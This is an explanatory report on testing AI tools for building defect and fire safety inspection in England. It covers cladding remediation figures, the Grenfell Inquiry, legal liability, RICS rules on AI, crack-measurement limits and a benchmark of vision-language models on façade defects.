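# Validating AI tools for building defect and fire safety inspection before regulators rely on them

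## What building inspections look for and how an inspection tool is scored

AI tools for building inspection analyze photographs, scans or paperwork about a building and report a finding, such as the position of a crack or the likely material of a wall. Validating a tool means testing it on buildings whose real condition is already known, to learn whether it is good enough for a stated job. Most of the calculations used to score these tools come from medicine, where doctors have long judged blood tests and scans in the same way.

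On 14 June 2017, a fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The tower was clad in aluminium composite material (ACM) panels, which had a combustible plastic core between two thin metal sheets. Panels with a far safer core look the same from the street. Since the fire, owners, lenders and the government have wanted to know what the walls of thousands of other buildings in England contain, but few people are qualified to tell them.

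### Three inspections

In a structural or façade survey, an engineer or building surveyor checks whether any part of a building is failing or about to fall off. They examine the walls, balconies and slabs from the ground, from ropes or a lifting platform, and increasingly with a drone. They note the width and direction of cracks, spalled concrete (concrete that has broken away from the surface), rust stains from the steel inside, bulging brickwork and loose panels. They also tap the concrete with a hammer, because it sounds hollow where it has separated beneath the surface. The client gets a written report with photographs and marked-up drawings, a ranking of the defects by urgency, and advice on repairs or further tests. Structural problems can force people to leave a building at short notice. Apps (2026), in *The transfer slab crisis deepens; eviction hearings begin on threatened estate*,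 reported the sudden evacuation of two east London towers over their transfer slabs, the thick concrete floors that transfer the load from columns above to columns below that are not directly beneath them.

A fire risk assessment covers the hazards and precautions in a building in use. English law requires the responsible person, usually the owner or manager, to have one made. The assessor walks the corridors and stairs, checks fire doors, alarms, signs, stored rubbish and anything that could start a fire, considers who lives there and how they would get out, and reads the maintenance records. Assessors do not normally open up walls. They write an assessment with a prioritised list of actions. For housing, the current British standard is BS 9792:2025, which includes a revised form for recording findings and updated guidance on residents with particular evacuation needs, according to Specification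 Online's *Revised standard to strengthen fire risk assessments in housing sector* (2025). A language model can fill in every box on the form fluently even if nobody has inspected the building.

An external wall appraisal is narrower and more specialised. Formally called a fire risk appraisal of external walls (FRAEW), it assesses how far fire could spread over the outside of a block of flats. The British Standards Institution wrote the code for these appraisals, *PAS 9980* (2022), for competent fire engineers and other competent building professionals. They first identify the wall's cladding panels, insulation, cavities, fixings, and the barriers meant to stop fire in the cavities. They use drawings and product records, and often an opening-up inspection, in which contractors take panels off to see what is behind them. The appraiser then considers the wall together with the building's height,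 escape routes and alarms, rates the risk, and gives a view on whether the wall needs work.

That last step is deliberately left to judgement. BSI tells appraisers to be proportionate, weighing the benefit of any work against its practicality and cost. The code partly replaced government advice from 2020 that was widely criticised for treating safe buildings as risky (O'Donovan, 2022). This flexibility leads to disagreement. When an owner and a developer dispute repairs, each side appoints its own fire engineers, who apply the same code and are likely to reach different conclusions (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*). A revision may change some of this. CWCT, a technical body for the façade industry, announced a draft for public comment in 2025, and by September 2026 Apps was referring to "the new PAS 9980" (Apps, 2026, *A fire in Poplar*).

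Official statistics also depend on these inspections. The Regulator of Social Housing (RSH, 2025) defines a life-critical fire safety defect as a failing identified by an external wall appraisal, a fire risk assessment or an equivalent, so a defect that inspectors miss does not appear in the landlord's return.

### What a camera can see

A person standing in the right place can see cracks, spalled concrete and a fire door with a broken closer, and a camera in the same place can record them. Cavity barriers are strips that close off the gap between the cladding and the wall behind it, a gap that would otherwise act like a chimney in a fire. But once the panels are on, nobody can see whether the builder fitted the barriers. Combustible insulation is usually hidden in the same gap.

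A photograph of a wall may not show what is inside it. Some panels on Neutron Tower in Poplar, east London, have steel faces and a core of polyisocyanurate foam, a plastic that burns and gives off toxic gas. A man died in a fire at the tower in September 2026 while it was awaiting repair, and the fire brigade and police were still investigating when Apps wrote about it. A photograph of one of these panels shows only the steel, but the façade contractor had described the foam on its own web page. Someone may also be able to identify the core from drawings or product records, or by opening up a panel.

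All three inspections involve hidden defects. A fire door can look perfect but have the wrong core. A transfer slab's strength depends on its thickness and the steel inside it, so its underside may look ordinary even if the slab is too weak.

If two walls look identical in photographs and only one has cavity barriers, no AI tool can tell them apart from the photographs, however much data it was trained on. It can still make an informed guess from things that tend to go with missing barriers, such as the building's age, height and style. That guess might be quite useful for deciding which wall to open first, but it can't replace opening the wall.

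### The size of the job

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) publishes a monthly count of residential buildings in England that are at least 11 metres tall and have unsafe cladding. Its *Building Safety Remediation* (2026) put the count at 4,697 at the end of July 2026. Work was complete on 1,833 of these buildings and under way on 718. The other 2,146 contain an estimated 104,000 homes. Work had not started on most of these buildings, and the ministry did not know the status of 78. On 13 November, Apps reported a newer official count of 4,732, with 1,878 finished and 2,111 not started.

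These totals include buildings whose owners have already replaced the cladding and leave out many that are probably dangerous, so 4,697 is not the number of dangerous buildings. A building is counted when it joins the ACM programme, when officials confirm that it qualifies for the government's Building Safety Fund or Cladding Safety Scheme, when a developer reports it, or when a social landlord records that it is paying for the work itself. A block whose landlord has applied for public money and is waiting for a decision is not counted.

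That last rule is new, and it greatly reduced the total. In the December 2025 figures, published in January 2026, the count fell by 1,487 in one month, from 5,613 to 4,126. Repair work accounted for hardly any of the fall, which MHCLG traced to social housing. Of the blocks removed, about 700 had applied to the Cladding Safety Scheme and were still being checked, about 500 had finished work but were missing from the new database, and about 450 were unfinished and appeared in neither the scheme nor the database. About 100 newly reported blocks were added.

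A second change came in the spring, when developers had to start reporting cladding work separately from other fire safety work. In the May 2026 figures, MHCLG counted 84 fewer buildings with cladding work started or finished than a month earlier, mainly because developers had reclassified buildings where only the other work had begun. In July the total rose by 228, but 194 of those were social blocks that landlords had newly added or whose records they had brought up to date, and most of these blocks had already been repaired. Month-to-month changes in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the pace of repairs.

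The ministry's estimate of how many buildings are affected, updated in March 2026, is a better measure of the demand for inspection. MHCLG estimates that 5,900 to 7,400 residential buildings of 11 metres or more have or had unsafe cladding. That includes 26–31% of the about 12,000 buildings of 18 metres and over, and 5–9% of the 39,000 to 59,000 buildings between 11 and 18 metres. The ministry expects another 1,100 to 2,600 buildings to need its programmes but has not yet confirmed which ones.

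Finding buildings with unsafe cladding is slow. According to MHCLG, councils in the early years used building plans, tests on similar buildings and inspections to work out which towers had ACM. Even so, 35 more high-rises with ACM have been found since the end of 2021, three of them in 2026. The National Audit Office's 2024 summary, *Government should publish a target date for ending cladding remediation*, reports that medium-rise blocks are harder to find because England has no compulsory register of them, and some owners are reluctant to look in case they find a problem that government funding does not cover. Apps reports that a bill now before Parliament would give owners 12 months from the day it becomes law to assess their external walls, at a time when façade engineers are already scarce.

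A tool that could sort tens of thousands of buildings from photographs, or do some of an assessor's writing, is attractive here. But I think the gain would probably be smaller than you might expect from the headline backlog.

The 2,146 buildings where work has not started have already been identified. Apps attributes most of the delay to lawsuits over who pays, non-cladding defects that government funds do not cover, and shortages of contractors. Faster inspection would do little about any of these and would help most with the blocks that nobody has yet examined.

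### Three kinds of tool

Image models for defects are the oldest of the three types of tool. Developers train a neural network on thousands of photographs in which people have marked cracks or spalling. The network then identifies defects in new photographs by labelling the whole picture, drawing a box around the defect or shading it pixel by pixel. Wall-material classifiers work in a similar way on pictures of whole façades, often from street-level imagery, and predict the material, such as brick, render or metal panel. Language models work on text, and can draft a fire risk assessment from an assessor's notes, summarise an old one or look for gaps in it. A vision-language model also accepts images, so an assessor can give it a photograph of a fire door and ask what is wrong. It doesn't need specific training on fire doors to answer, so it is easy to try, but its performance is hard to predict.

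### Scoring a tool

The basic scoring is the same for every tool. Suppose 30 of 100 residential towers have unsafe cladding, a share within the ministry's range for buildings of 18 metres and over. A hypothetical tool flags or clears each tower. Engineers then determine whether the cladding on each one is unsafe, including the towers the tool cleared.

| | Unsafe cladding | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
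| Tool flags it | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Tool clears it | 3 | 56 | 59 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the tool finds, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound buildings that it correctly passes, 56 of 70, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all buildings that have the defect, 30 of 100, or 30%.

Predictive value is the probability that what the tool reported about a particular tower is right, which is what an owner or resident would want to know. Of the 41 flagged towers, 27 are unsafe, so a flag is right 66% of the time. Of the 59 cleared towers, 56 are sound, so a clearance is right 95% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, and predictive values across the rows. People often confuse the two kinds of measure, and a supplier who advertises "90%" may mean either. Predictive value depends on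 prevalence, so a flag from the same tool would be less likely to be right among medium-rise blocks, where unsafe cladding is rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 83% here. It is the least informative of these numbers because a tool that cleared every tower without inspecting any would still score 70% while missing all 30 unsafe ones.

Every figure in such a table can change with the unit of counting and the size of the defects. If a façade has ten cracks and the model finds one, its sensitivity is 10% when scored by crack but 100% when scored by building. Size matters because any tool will find a wide crack more easily than a hairline one. For cracks, engineers therefore often prefer to give the probability of detection as a function of defect size, rather than a single sensitivity figure.

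The two columns also depend on knowing the true finding, called the ground truth. For a visible crack, this is fairly easy to establish because a surveyor can go and measure it. For a missing cavity barrier, it takes an opening-up inspection. "Unsafe cladding" is harder still because the label mixes fact with opinion. A laboratory can test whether the insulation burns, but whether the wall is acceptable on that particular building is a judgement under PAS 9980, and a tool's answer may match one engineer's judgement but not another's.

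## Settling who answers for the inspection

Two competent engineers can apply PAS 9980 to the same wall and disagree, so someone has to take responsibility for the conclusion. In England that is always a person or a company, never software. The law puts most of the responsibility on whoever owns or manages the building and some on the professionals they hire. Anyone planning to test an AI tool needs to know this first, because the test has to satisfy the people who would answer for a mistake.

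### What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found

The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024. Its panel described how the tower's fire risk assessor, the council's building control department and several manufacturers could each have revealed the danger but did not.

The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which ran the borough's council housing, hired the assessor, Carl Stokes, to assess its buildings. His one-person firm earned nearly £250,000 from the work, according to Barker's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 36*. According to MHCLG's *Fire Risk Assessors Consultation* (2026), the Inquiry concluded that Stokes had misrepresented his experience and qualifications, some of which he had invented, and that he was not fit to assess a building as large and complex as Grenfell, let alone everything the TMO managed. It also found that he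 missed critical hazards and did not check whether anyone had dealt with those already on record. The Inquiry's lawyers pressed him on whether he had gone beyond his expertise in advising on the cladding, as Apps reported in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 37*.

The London Fire Brigade had told the TMO that it doubted Stokes's competence. The TMO kept relying on him and had no arrangements for checking the quality of his work, which in the Inquiry's view made the danger worse. An owner who buys an AI tool and never checks its output would be in much the same position.

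Building control checks that construction work complies with the Building Regulations. The council's own department did this job for the refurbishment that put the cladding on Grenfell Tower. The Inquiry found that the department failed in its basic function of making sure the design complied, and that it bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition when the work finished. The surveyor in charge was overworked and poorly trained. The council still issued a completion certificate, which wrongly indicated that the work complied.

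The product data were wrong too. The Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, hid how badly they burned when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resisting boards to its test wall and left them out of its description of the test. A tool that identifies a wall from records could therefore name the right product and still be wrong about the fire risk, if the manufacturer had misled people about how the product burns.

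The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's recommendations included a single construction regulator, a licensing scheme for contractors, a properly regulated profession of fire engineers and compulsory accreditation for fire risk assessors. The government has accepted all the recommendations in principle, but most of the changes that affect inspection are still to come.

### The duties in force

The main law on fire safety in occupied buildings is the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005, or Fire Safety Order. It covers non-domestic premises in England and Wales, including the shared parts of blocks of flats. Article 9 requires the responsible person to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks. The Fire Safety Act 2021 made clear that, for a block of flats, the assessment includes the outside walls and the front doors of the flats.

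Article 5(3) extends the duty to anyone else with some control of the premises, to the extent of that control, and MHCLG notes that this might include a person who helps with the assessment. A breach that puts people at risk of death or serious injury is a crime, punishable by an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

The Order's competence test is loose. Article 18 requires the responsible person to appoint competent people to help with fire precautions, and defines them as having "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to do it properly. The definition doesn't require an exam, registration or licence. In 2022 Parliament passed a plainer rule that owners could appoint only competent people to help with the assessment itself. Ministers left that rule out when they brought the neighbouring provisions into force in October 2023.

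Owners may also do the assessment themselves. Government guidance advises those who cannot apply it to get expert help, and warns that complex premises will probably need someone with comprehensive training or experience. An owner who ignores this advice does not break the law simply by being unqualified, but the assessment must be good enough.

The Building Safety Act 2022 adds a stricter regime for higher-risk buildings, which are those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with two or more homes. Hospitals, care homes, hotels, prisons and barracks fall outside it. According to the *Building Safety Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the accountable person must manage the risks of fire spread and structural failure, and must present a safety case to the Building Safety Regulator arguing that the building is safe to live in. The regulator can then issue a building assessment certificate.

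Two of the Act's other duties affect anyone who uses an AI tool on a tower. One requires the accountable person to keep the golden thread, a digital record of the building, accurate and up to date. If a tool wrongly labels a wall as mineral wool and brick, and the label goes into this record, the next manager and assessor may take it as fact. The sensible precaution is to record how each finding was reached, including the tool and version, the photographs and whether anyone opened the wall.

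Under occurrence reporting, accountable persons must also tell the regulator about fire and structural safety problems serious enough to threaten lives. An unconfirmed flag from a crack detector is probably not such a problem, but a confirmed one might be. An accountable person who runs a tool over forty towers therefore needs to decide beforehand who will check the flags, and how quickly. Otherwise they could have a list of possible dangers that nobody has looked at, which would be hard to justify after an accident.

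### What is changing

Fire risk assessment is not a regulated profession. It has no single professional body, and assessors need no qualification to practise. In 2018 Dame Judith Hackitt, who reviewed the building regulations for the government after the Grenfell Tower fire, wrote that assessments were often "little more than a 'tick box' exercise". In a 2023 government survey, only 46% of the assessors who replied belonged to a certification or registration scheme, and half did no formal refresher training. Assessors who answer surveys about competence are probably keener than average, so the figures for all assessors may well be worse.

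The industry has responded with a standard, BS 8674:2025, which lists the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviour an assessor should have. It complements BS 9792, the standard for assessing housing. BS 8674 applies to individuals, as its full title shows, so a supplier cannot sensibly advertise a tool as meeting it. Meeting the standard also does not qualify an assessor to appraise external walls, because someone who is good at checking stairs and alarms may know little about insulation.

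The standard is voluntary. From 26 March to 18 June 2026, the government consulted on making certification compulsory, including how to define the job, what powers a regulator would need, and whether responsible persons should still be able to assess their own buildings. In an earlier consultation in 2020, 96% of respondents wanted compulsory competence requirements for those who help owners, so there is little dispute over the principle, but the timing is less clear. Dixon (2026), the minister who launched the consultation, promised next steps "in due course", and the department intends to legislate when parliamentary time allows.

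Certified assessors would come under the planned single construction regulator. MHCLG published a prospectus for the regulator in December 2025 and aims to publish a strategy for all the building professions in spring 2027. A company developing a tool for assessors therefore cannot yet know what qualifications its users will need or which body will discipline them.

PAS 9980 is also being revised. Consultation on the new draft closed on 6 June 2025, but BSI's catalogue still listed *PAS 9980:2022* (2022) as current in late May 2026. That month the government said it would legally require surveys of this kind to follow the PAS 9980 framework, as Fire Safety Matters reported in *Remediation Bill confirmed in The Kings Speech*. The revision complicates validation because a wall rated tolerable under the old edition might get a different rating under the new one. Anyone who tests a tool against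 past appraisals should record which edition each appraiser used.

The remediation bill that Apps described is the Building Safety (Remediation of Unsafe Cladding etc) Bill. UK Parliament's *Order Paper for 26 October 2026* (2026) listed its second reading, the first full debate on it, for that day. Besides the 12 months for assessing the walls, owners would have 15 months after the bill becomes law to produce a plan for fixing them, and would then have to do the work "as soon as possible". Penalties for missing these deadlines would rise to £500,000. Deliberately leaving a building unrepaired without a reasonable excuse would become a crime carrying up to two years in prison, and individual company directors could be held responsible. The public sector could take over where work had stopped completely.

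Loc (2026) reported in *Building safety crisis drains leaseholder finances* that manufacturers linked to unsafe cladding and insulation would have to contribute to repair costs. Apps thinks the bill will work on a small number of owners who refuse to act but do much less about the rest. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* also expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain.

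The deadlines would probably increase demand for AI tools. An owner who has 12 months to assess a wall and cannot find a façade engineer will be tempted by a supplier offering an answer from photographs in a week. The financial penalties Apps describes are for being late, so a careless assessment that arrives on time might bring the owner no trouble for years.

In Scotland, by contrast, ministers can assess buildings themselves under a cladding law that became an Act on 21 June 2024 (Scottish Parliament, *Housing (Cladding Remediation) (Scotland) Bill*). They can arrange a "single-building assessment" and the resulting repairs, and can order people out if necessary (Scottish Parliament, *Explanatory Notes*). They must also keep a register of the assessments and completed work.

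England leaves owners to commission their own appraisals. A government that commissions assessments itself can decide once, for every building, what evidence it will accept from a tool. It also collects comparable findings that could be used for testing. But if it accepts a bad tool, the same mistake could be repeated across the country. English owners would make more varied mistakes, and somebody might notice the disagreement.

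### Professional rules on using AI

The most specific rules on AI in inspections come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body for surveyors. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard that has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. The standard applies when the output of an AI system has a material impact on a surveying service. One of its examples is an output that recommends which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The standard therefore covers most of what inspection tools do, including triage, where a tool only determines what a human looks at first.

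Before using such a system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the right tool for the task and what would happen if the system were wrong. It must keep a register of the AI systems it uses and review a separate risk register at least every quarter. It must also tell clients in advance and in writing when and why it will use AI, and whether they can opt out.

When an AI tool returns an output, the surveyor must make a written decision about its reliability, covering the assumptions behind the output, any concerns and the reasons for them, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. RICS explains in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* that a surveyor must take responsibility for the result because the AI system cannot.

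A firm that processes thousands of images does not have to do this for each one, but it must check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output. Random sampling is a good rule because it includes walls that the tool cleared as well as those it flagged. But the standard does not specify how to check the samples. If the surveyor only looks at the same photograph again, both the surveyor and the tool will miss an absent cavity barrier.

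The standard is weakest on whether the tool works. Firms must ask suppliers for at least six kinds of information, including the system's environmental impact, the quality of its training data and the extent of the supplier's liability, but the system's measured error rate is not among them. Firms must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but a firm that wrote "not tested" would seem to satisfy that clause. The firm would then struggle to justify its reliability decision, and that difficulty will probably be what pushes firms to test. RICS expects judges to take its professional standards into account, so an expert witness could ask about those records years later.

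The standard also does not bind everyone who does this work. Many fire risk assessors and fire engineers are not RICS members, and neither are most owners.

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not fill the gap. Pullinger and Rowlands cite it as an example of legislation that members must obey where it applies. The Act imposes its heaviest duties, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by listed EU product laws that require an independent check (lifts are an example), or its use may be listed in the Act's third annex, which covers areas such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services.

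The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include building inspection. The closest entry is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A crack detector, a cladding classifier or a program that drafts fire risk assessments will therefore normally fall outside the high-risk duties, even when sold in the EU. AI built into the safety gear of a lift could fall inside them. The Act is not part of English law, though it can apply to a British supplier that sells into the EU.

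### If a tool clears a wall that turns out to be combustible

Suppose a company owns a 20-metre block of flats. An image classifier predicts from street photographs that the building's wall panels are solid aluminium, which does not burn. A fire engineer accepts the prediction and signs an external wall appraisal that rates the risk as low, and the company files the appraisal. Two years later, a contractor removes a panel to fix a leak and finds a plastic core. The Fire Safety Order and the Building Safety Act do not mention AI, so liability depends on ordinary legal principles.

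As responsible person and accountable person, the owner must still control the risk from the wall, whatever its appraisal said. The courts will be more interested in the wall than in the report. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Building safety update* (2026) describes a case about defects at Hallings Wharf Studios, in which a tribunal decided that the developer Hollybrook must pay the government £3.68 million. The tribunal found that all the external wall systems posed a fire risk and that any level of fire risk was enough under the 2022 Act. It also accepted that it was reasonable not to revisit the repair plans when the new PAS 9980 guidance came in. If any level of fire risk is enough, a signed appraisal with a low rating would not by itself show that a wall with a plastic core is free of defects.

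Whether the owner has committed a crime is a separate matter. The Fire Safety Order allows a defence for someone who took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. An owner who hired a qualified engineer and asked how the engineer had identified the panels has a fair chance of succeeding with it, and a much better chance than one who bought the cheapest desktop report knowing it was based on photographs. An employer cannot use the default of an employee or of the competent person it appointed as a defence.

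The engineer's liability depends on how they reached the answer. Professionals normally promise reasonable skill and care, not a correct answer, so the owner would have to show that a competent engineer would not have signed on this evidence. Here that looks easy, because a competent appraiser knows that a street photograph does not show a panel's core, whatever the tool's confidence score. The claim would be much harder to win if the engineer had also found the product name in the building's records and checked it against an opening-up inspection of two panels, but the contractor had used a different panel elsewhere. Both results depend mainly on whether the engineer had independent evidence about the core, and the AI tool makes little difference.

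An engineer who belongs to RICS would also have to produce the written reliability decision. A good one might help the engineer's defence, but a missing or copied one would be evidence against the engineer in a disciplinary hearing, and probably in court too.

The engineer's firm could then try to recover its loss from the supplier of the tool, though its chances depend mostly on the contract. If the supplier sold the classifier as a way of ranking buildings for inspection, and the engineer used it to clear one, the supplier has a strong defence. The firm has a better case if the supplier claimed in its sales material that the tool could identify combustible panels from the street. A cap on liability could still limit what the firm recovers, which is one reason RICS makes firms ask about the supplier's liability before they buy. Residents have no contract with the supplier, and a direct claim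 for negligence would be difficult and largely untested.

The manufacturer is also answerable if the misidentification started with false product data. The classifier would then have named the panel correctly but been wrong about how it burns, through no fault of the engineer. This is close to what happened with the insulation at Grenfell, and the bill's levy on manufacturers seems fairest in such cases.

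In the opposite case, the tool flags the wall as possibly combustible, the engineer overrules it without opening anything up, and the wall burns. The flag stays in the owner's files. Under the new bill, a prosecutor could use it to help prove that the owner deliberately left the building unrepaired, whereas an honestly mistaken clearance would probably be evidence against this. An owner who uses a tool therefore gets little legal protection from its clearances, and acquires a list of warnings that they will have to answer for. Some owners may prefer not to know, as the National Audit Office found with inspections generally, so regulators have a reason to want the flags disclosed.

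### Could a tool be the competent person?

Under the present law, an AI tool could not be appointed as a competent person. Article 18 requires the responsible person to appoint competent persons, and in English law a person is a human being or an organisation such as a company. A company could be appointed and do most of the work with software, but the company itself would have to be competent.

There are practical reasons for this as well as the wording. A court can fine a company or jail an assessor, and a professional body can expel one, but a tool has no money, insurance or career to lose. The supplier does have money and insurance, so a buyer should care a great deal about what the supplier has agreed to be liable for.

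It makes more sense to treat the AI tool as an instrument, like a moisture meter. People ask whether a moisture meter has been calibrated, whether it suits the material, and whether the surveyor knows when to distrust it, not whether it is competent. An AI tool needs the same evidence, but that evidence is harder to get because a moisture meter behaves in much the same way on every wall of a given type, and an image classifier may not.

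Comparing an AI tool to a meter works less well as the tool takes on more of the job. A surveyor fits a meter's single reading into a larger judgement, but a language model can write the whole assessment, and a person who signs twenty of these a day is not exercising much judgement of their own. Inspectors also tend to defer to tools. An assessor should be able to say what they would have concluded without the tool. If they cannot, their signature shows who is liable but gives little assurance about the building.

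Requiring a human signature could make buildings less safe if a tool were more reliable than the average assessor at some task, particularly where it meant waiting a year for an assessor. The human standard is not high. Stokes fell short even though the TMO had appointed him, and the law recognises an untrained owner as able to assess a building but does not recognise software that may have passed far more tests. This is a reason to let competent people rely on well-tested tools, but someone must still answer for the test results and for noticing when a building is unlike those in the test.

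The more immediate problem is that the responsible person for a small block can currently photograph the stairwell, ask a chatbot for a fire risk assessment and adopt the result as their own without anyone trained seeing it. Neither the RICS standard nor the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to an owner who does this. If the assessment is inadequate, the owner has broken the Fire Safety Order, but the fire service may not find out until it inspects the building or attends a fire. The government's decision on whether owners may keep assessing their own buildings will therefore also determine how many AI-written assessments go unchecked by a competent person.

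## Checking what image models can find on structures and façades

RICS expects surveyors to write down the assumptions behind an AI tool's output before they rely on it. To do this for a crack detector, they need to know roughly how the software gets from a photograph to a finding and where it can go wrong.

### From photograph to condition grade

The process starts with a camera, on a drone or in someone's hand. The most important number at this stage is how much wall each pixel covers, which engineers call the ground sampling distance. For a camera pointing squarely at the wall,

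*r = p × d / f*

where *d* is the distance to the wall, *f* is the focal length of the lens and *p* is the width of one pixel on the sensor. If the distance doubles, each pixel covers twice as much wall. A crack much narrower than a pixel barely darkens it, and no later step can bring it back. Blur, shadow and a slanting view make matters worse.

A neural network then labels the picture. Most networks take small images, so developers shrink the photograph or cut it into tiles. Shrinking can erase a hairline crack, and tiling can split one crack into several. The network gives each box or pixel a confidence score, and the developer sets the threshold above which it counts as a defect. A low threshold catches more cracks but also mistakes more cables, joints and window edges for cracks.

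*Inspect Any Crack* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) describes software that finds cracks in concrete and then measures them. It bridges small gaps in a crack's outline, deletes specks of a few pixels as noise, and thins the remaining shape to a centreline. It calculates the width at each point on the line as twice the distance to the nearest edge, so an outline that is one pixel too wide on each side makes the width two pixels too large. The software then converts pixels to millimetres, using either the lens data stored with the photograph and the distance to the wall, or an object of known size in the picture.

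To see how distance affects the result, they photographed a 1.5 mm crack with a phone from 11 distances. Five of them show the pattern:

| Distance from wall | Wall covered by one pixel | Width reported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.051 mm | 1.50 mm |
| 30 cm | 0.076 mm | 1.52 mm |
| 40 cm | 0.101 mm | 2.02 mm |
| 60 cm | 0.152 mm | 3.39 mm |
| 120 cm | 0.303 mm | 6.06 mm |

At 120 cm the software found only part of the crack, in four separate pieces. Rostami and colleagues recommend 0.08 mm per pixel or finer. They base this on one point on one crack, so the exact limit may differ on other walls.

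Within that limit the software did well. Its width measurements differed from caliper measurements by 7.3% on average at 41 points on ten other cracks. But the narrowest of those points was 0.5 mm wide. Under American guidance, cracks below 0.2 mm are hairline and those from 0.2 to 0.5 mm are fine, so the test included no hairline widths and only the upper limit of the fine range.

Drones work much further away. Fan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *UAV and Deep Learning for Automated Detection and Visualization of Façade Defects*, surveyed three housing estates in Shenzhen and recommended flying 5–10 metres from low-rise buildings and about 20–25 metres from high-rise ones. With a lens equivalent to 24 mm, like the phone's, and a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel picture, the formula gives about 1.8 mm of wall per pixel at 5 metres and 7.2 mm at 20 metres. Such a picture can show where a wide or stained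 crack runs, but it cannot support a reported width of 0.3 mm. Reaching 0.08 mm per pixel from 5 metres would take a telephoto lens equivalent to about 540 mm. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for the millimetres per pixel before asking about accuracy.

The last step turns measurements into a grade. Rostami and colleagues score each photograph from 0 to 100:

*Severity = 100 × (W / (W + W₅₀))^q × ((1 + A) / 2)^n*

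Here *W* is the greatest crack width, *W₅₀* is half the width that the chosen inspection standard treats as critical, *A* is the share of the photograph that the crack network spans, and *q* and *n* are weights. Because *A* is a share of the photograph, framing affects the grade. Suppose the critical width and the greatest crack width are both 1 mm, and both weights are 1. A network that spans a fifth of the photograph scores 40. If the photographer steps back to twice the distance, the same network spans a twentieth and scores 35, even if the software measures the width correctly.

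Someone also has to match the grade to the right balcony or panel. Fan and colleagues did this by projecting their findings onto a 3D model of each building. *Intelligent Recognition of Building Facade Defects* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 sources and concluded that the main bottleneck is the missing link between detecting a defect and deciding on repairs to a particular component, more than the accuracy of any one model.

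### What the research scores measure

Researchers score a model by comparing its output with boxes or outlines that people have approved. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the predictive value of a flag within that test set. F1 combines them:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

For outlines and boxes, researchers also measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the model and the person marked divided by the area that either marked. To calculate average precision (AP), they usually count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, then average the precision over the whole range of recall, from a setting that flags almost nothing to one that flags almost everything. A stricter version repeats this at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all defect types.

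A small error in position lowers intersection over union (IoU) much more for thin defects than for wide ones. If a crack is three pixels wide and the model's outline is one pixel off to the side, the IoU is 2/4, or 50%. The same error on a patch of spalling 100 pixels wide gives 98%. Either outline would be good enough for an inspector who only wants to know where to look. But an IoU of 50% could also come from a model that traced half the cracks perfectly and missed the rest.

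Counting pixels can also hide a missed defect. Suppose a photograph contains a crack 1,000 pixels long and ten wide, and a hairline crack 500 pixels long and two wide. A model that finds only the larger crack has a pixel recall of 91%, although it missed one of the two cracks, and the hairline might be where a balcony joins the building. Pixel accuracy is even more misleading. In the public collection that Rostami and colleagues used for training, cracks fill 1.9% of the average image, so a model that marked nothing would be about 98% accurate.

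When a tool reports nothing on a balcony, an inspector wants to know how likely it is that the balcony still has a defect that matters. The usual metrics don't measure this. Recall counts a scratch in the plaster the same as a crack at the root of the balcony. Precision depends on how common defects were in the test photographs. F1 and IoU ignore the sound areas that the model correctly left unmarked, so an inspector can't use them to judge how far to trust a report of no defects.

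### DefectBench

Zhong, Gao and colleagues published DefectBench, the broadest test of general AI models on façades, in *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (March 2026). They wanted to know whether vision-language models could inspect a building without special training.

The test images came from 12 public datasets with about 90,000 images in total. Software removed blurred pictures, near-duplicates and photographs with cluttered or irrelevant backgrounds, so the test images were cleaner than those from a real survey. Experts then corrected boxes and outlines that other models had drafted. This left 1,488 images containing 4,527 defects. The test used 487 of these images from four classes: cracks, material loss, surface stains and "external fixings", which covers plants, graffiti and dirt. The reported class sizes add up to only 475.

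Eighteen models answered up to four questions about each photograph in one conversation. They had to name the types of defect, count them, draw a box around each one and describe where the defects were in relation to one another. The table gives six of the models' scores for naming and locating defects.

| Model | Naming: precision | Naming: recall | Locating: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
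| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.6V (Z.ai) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

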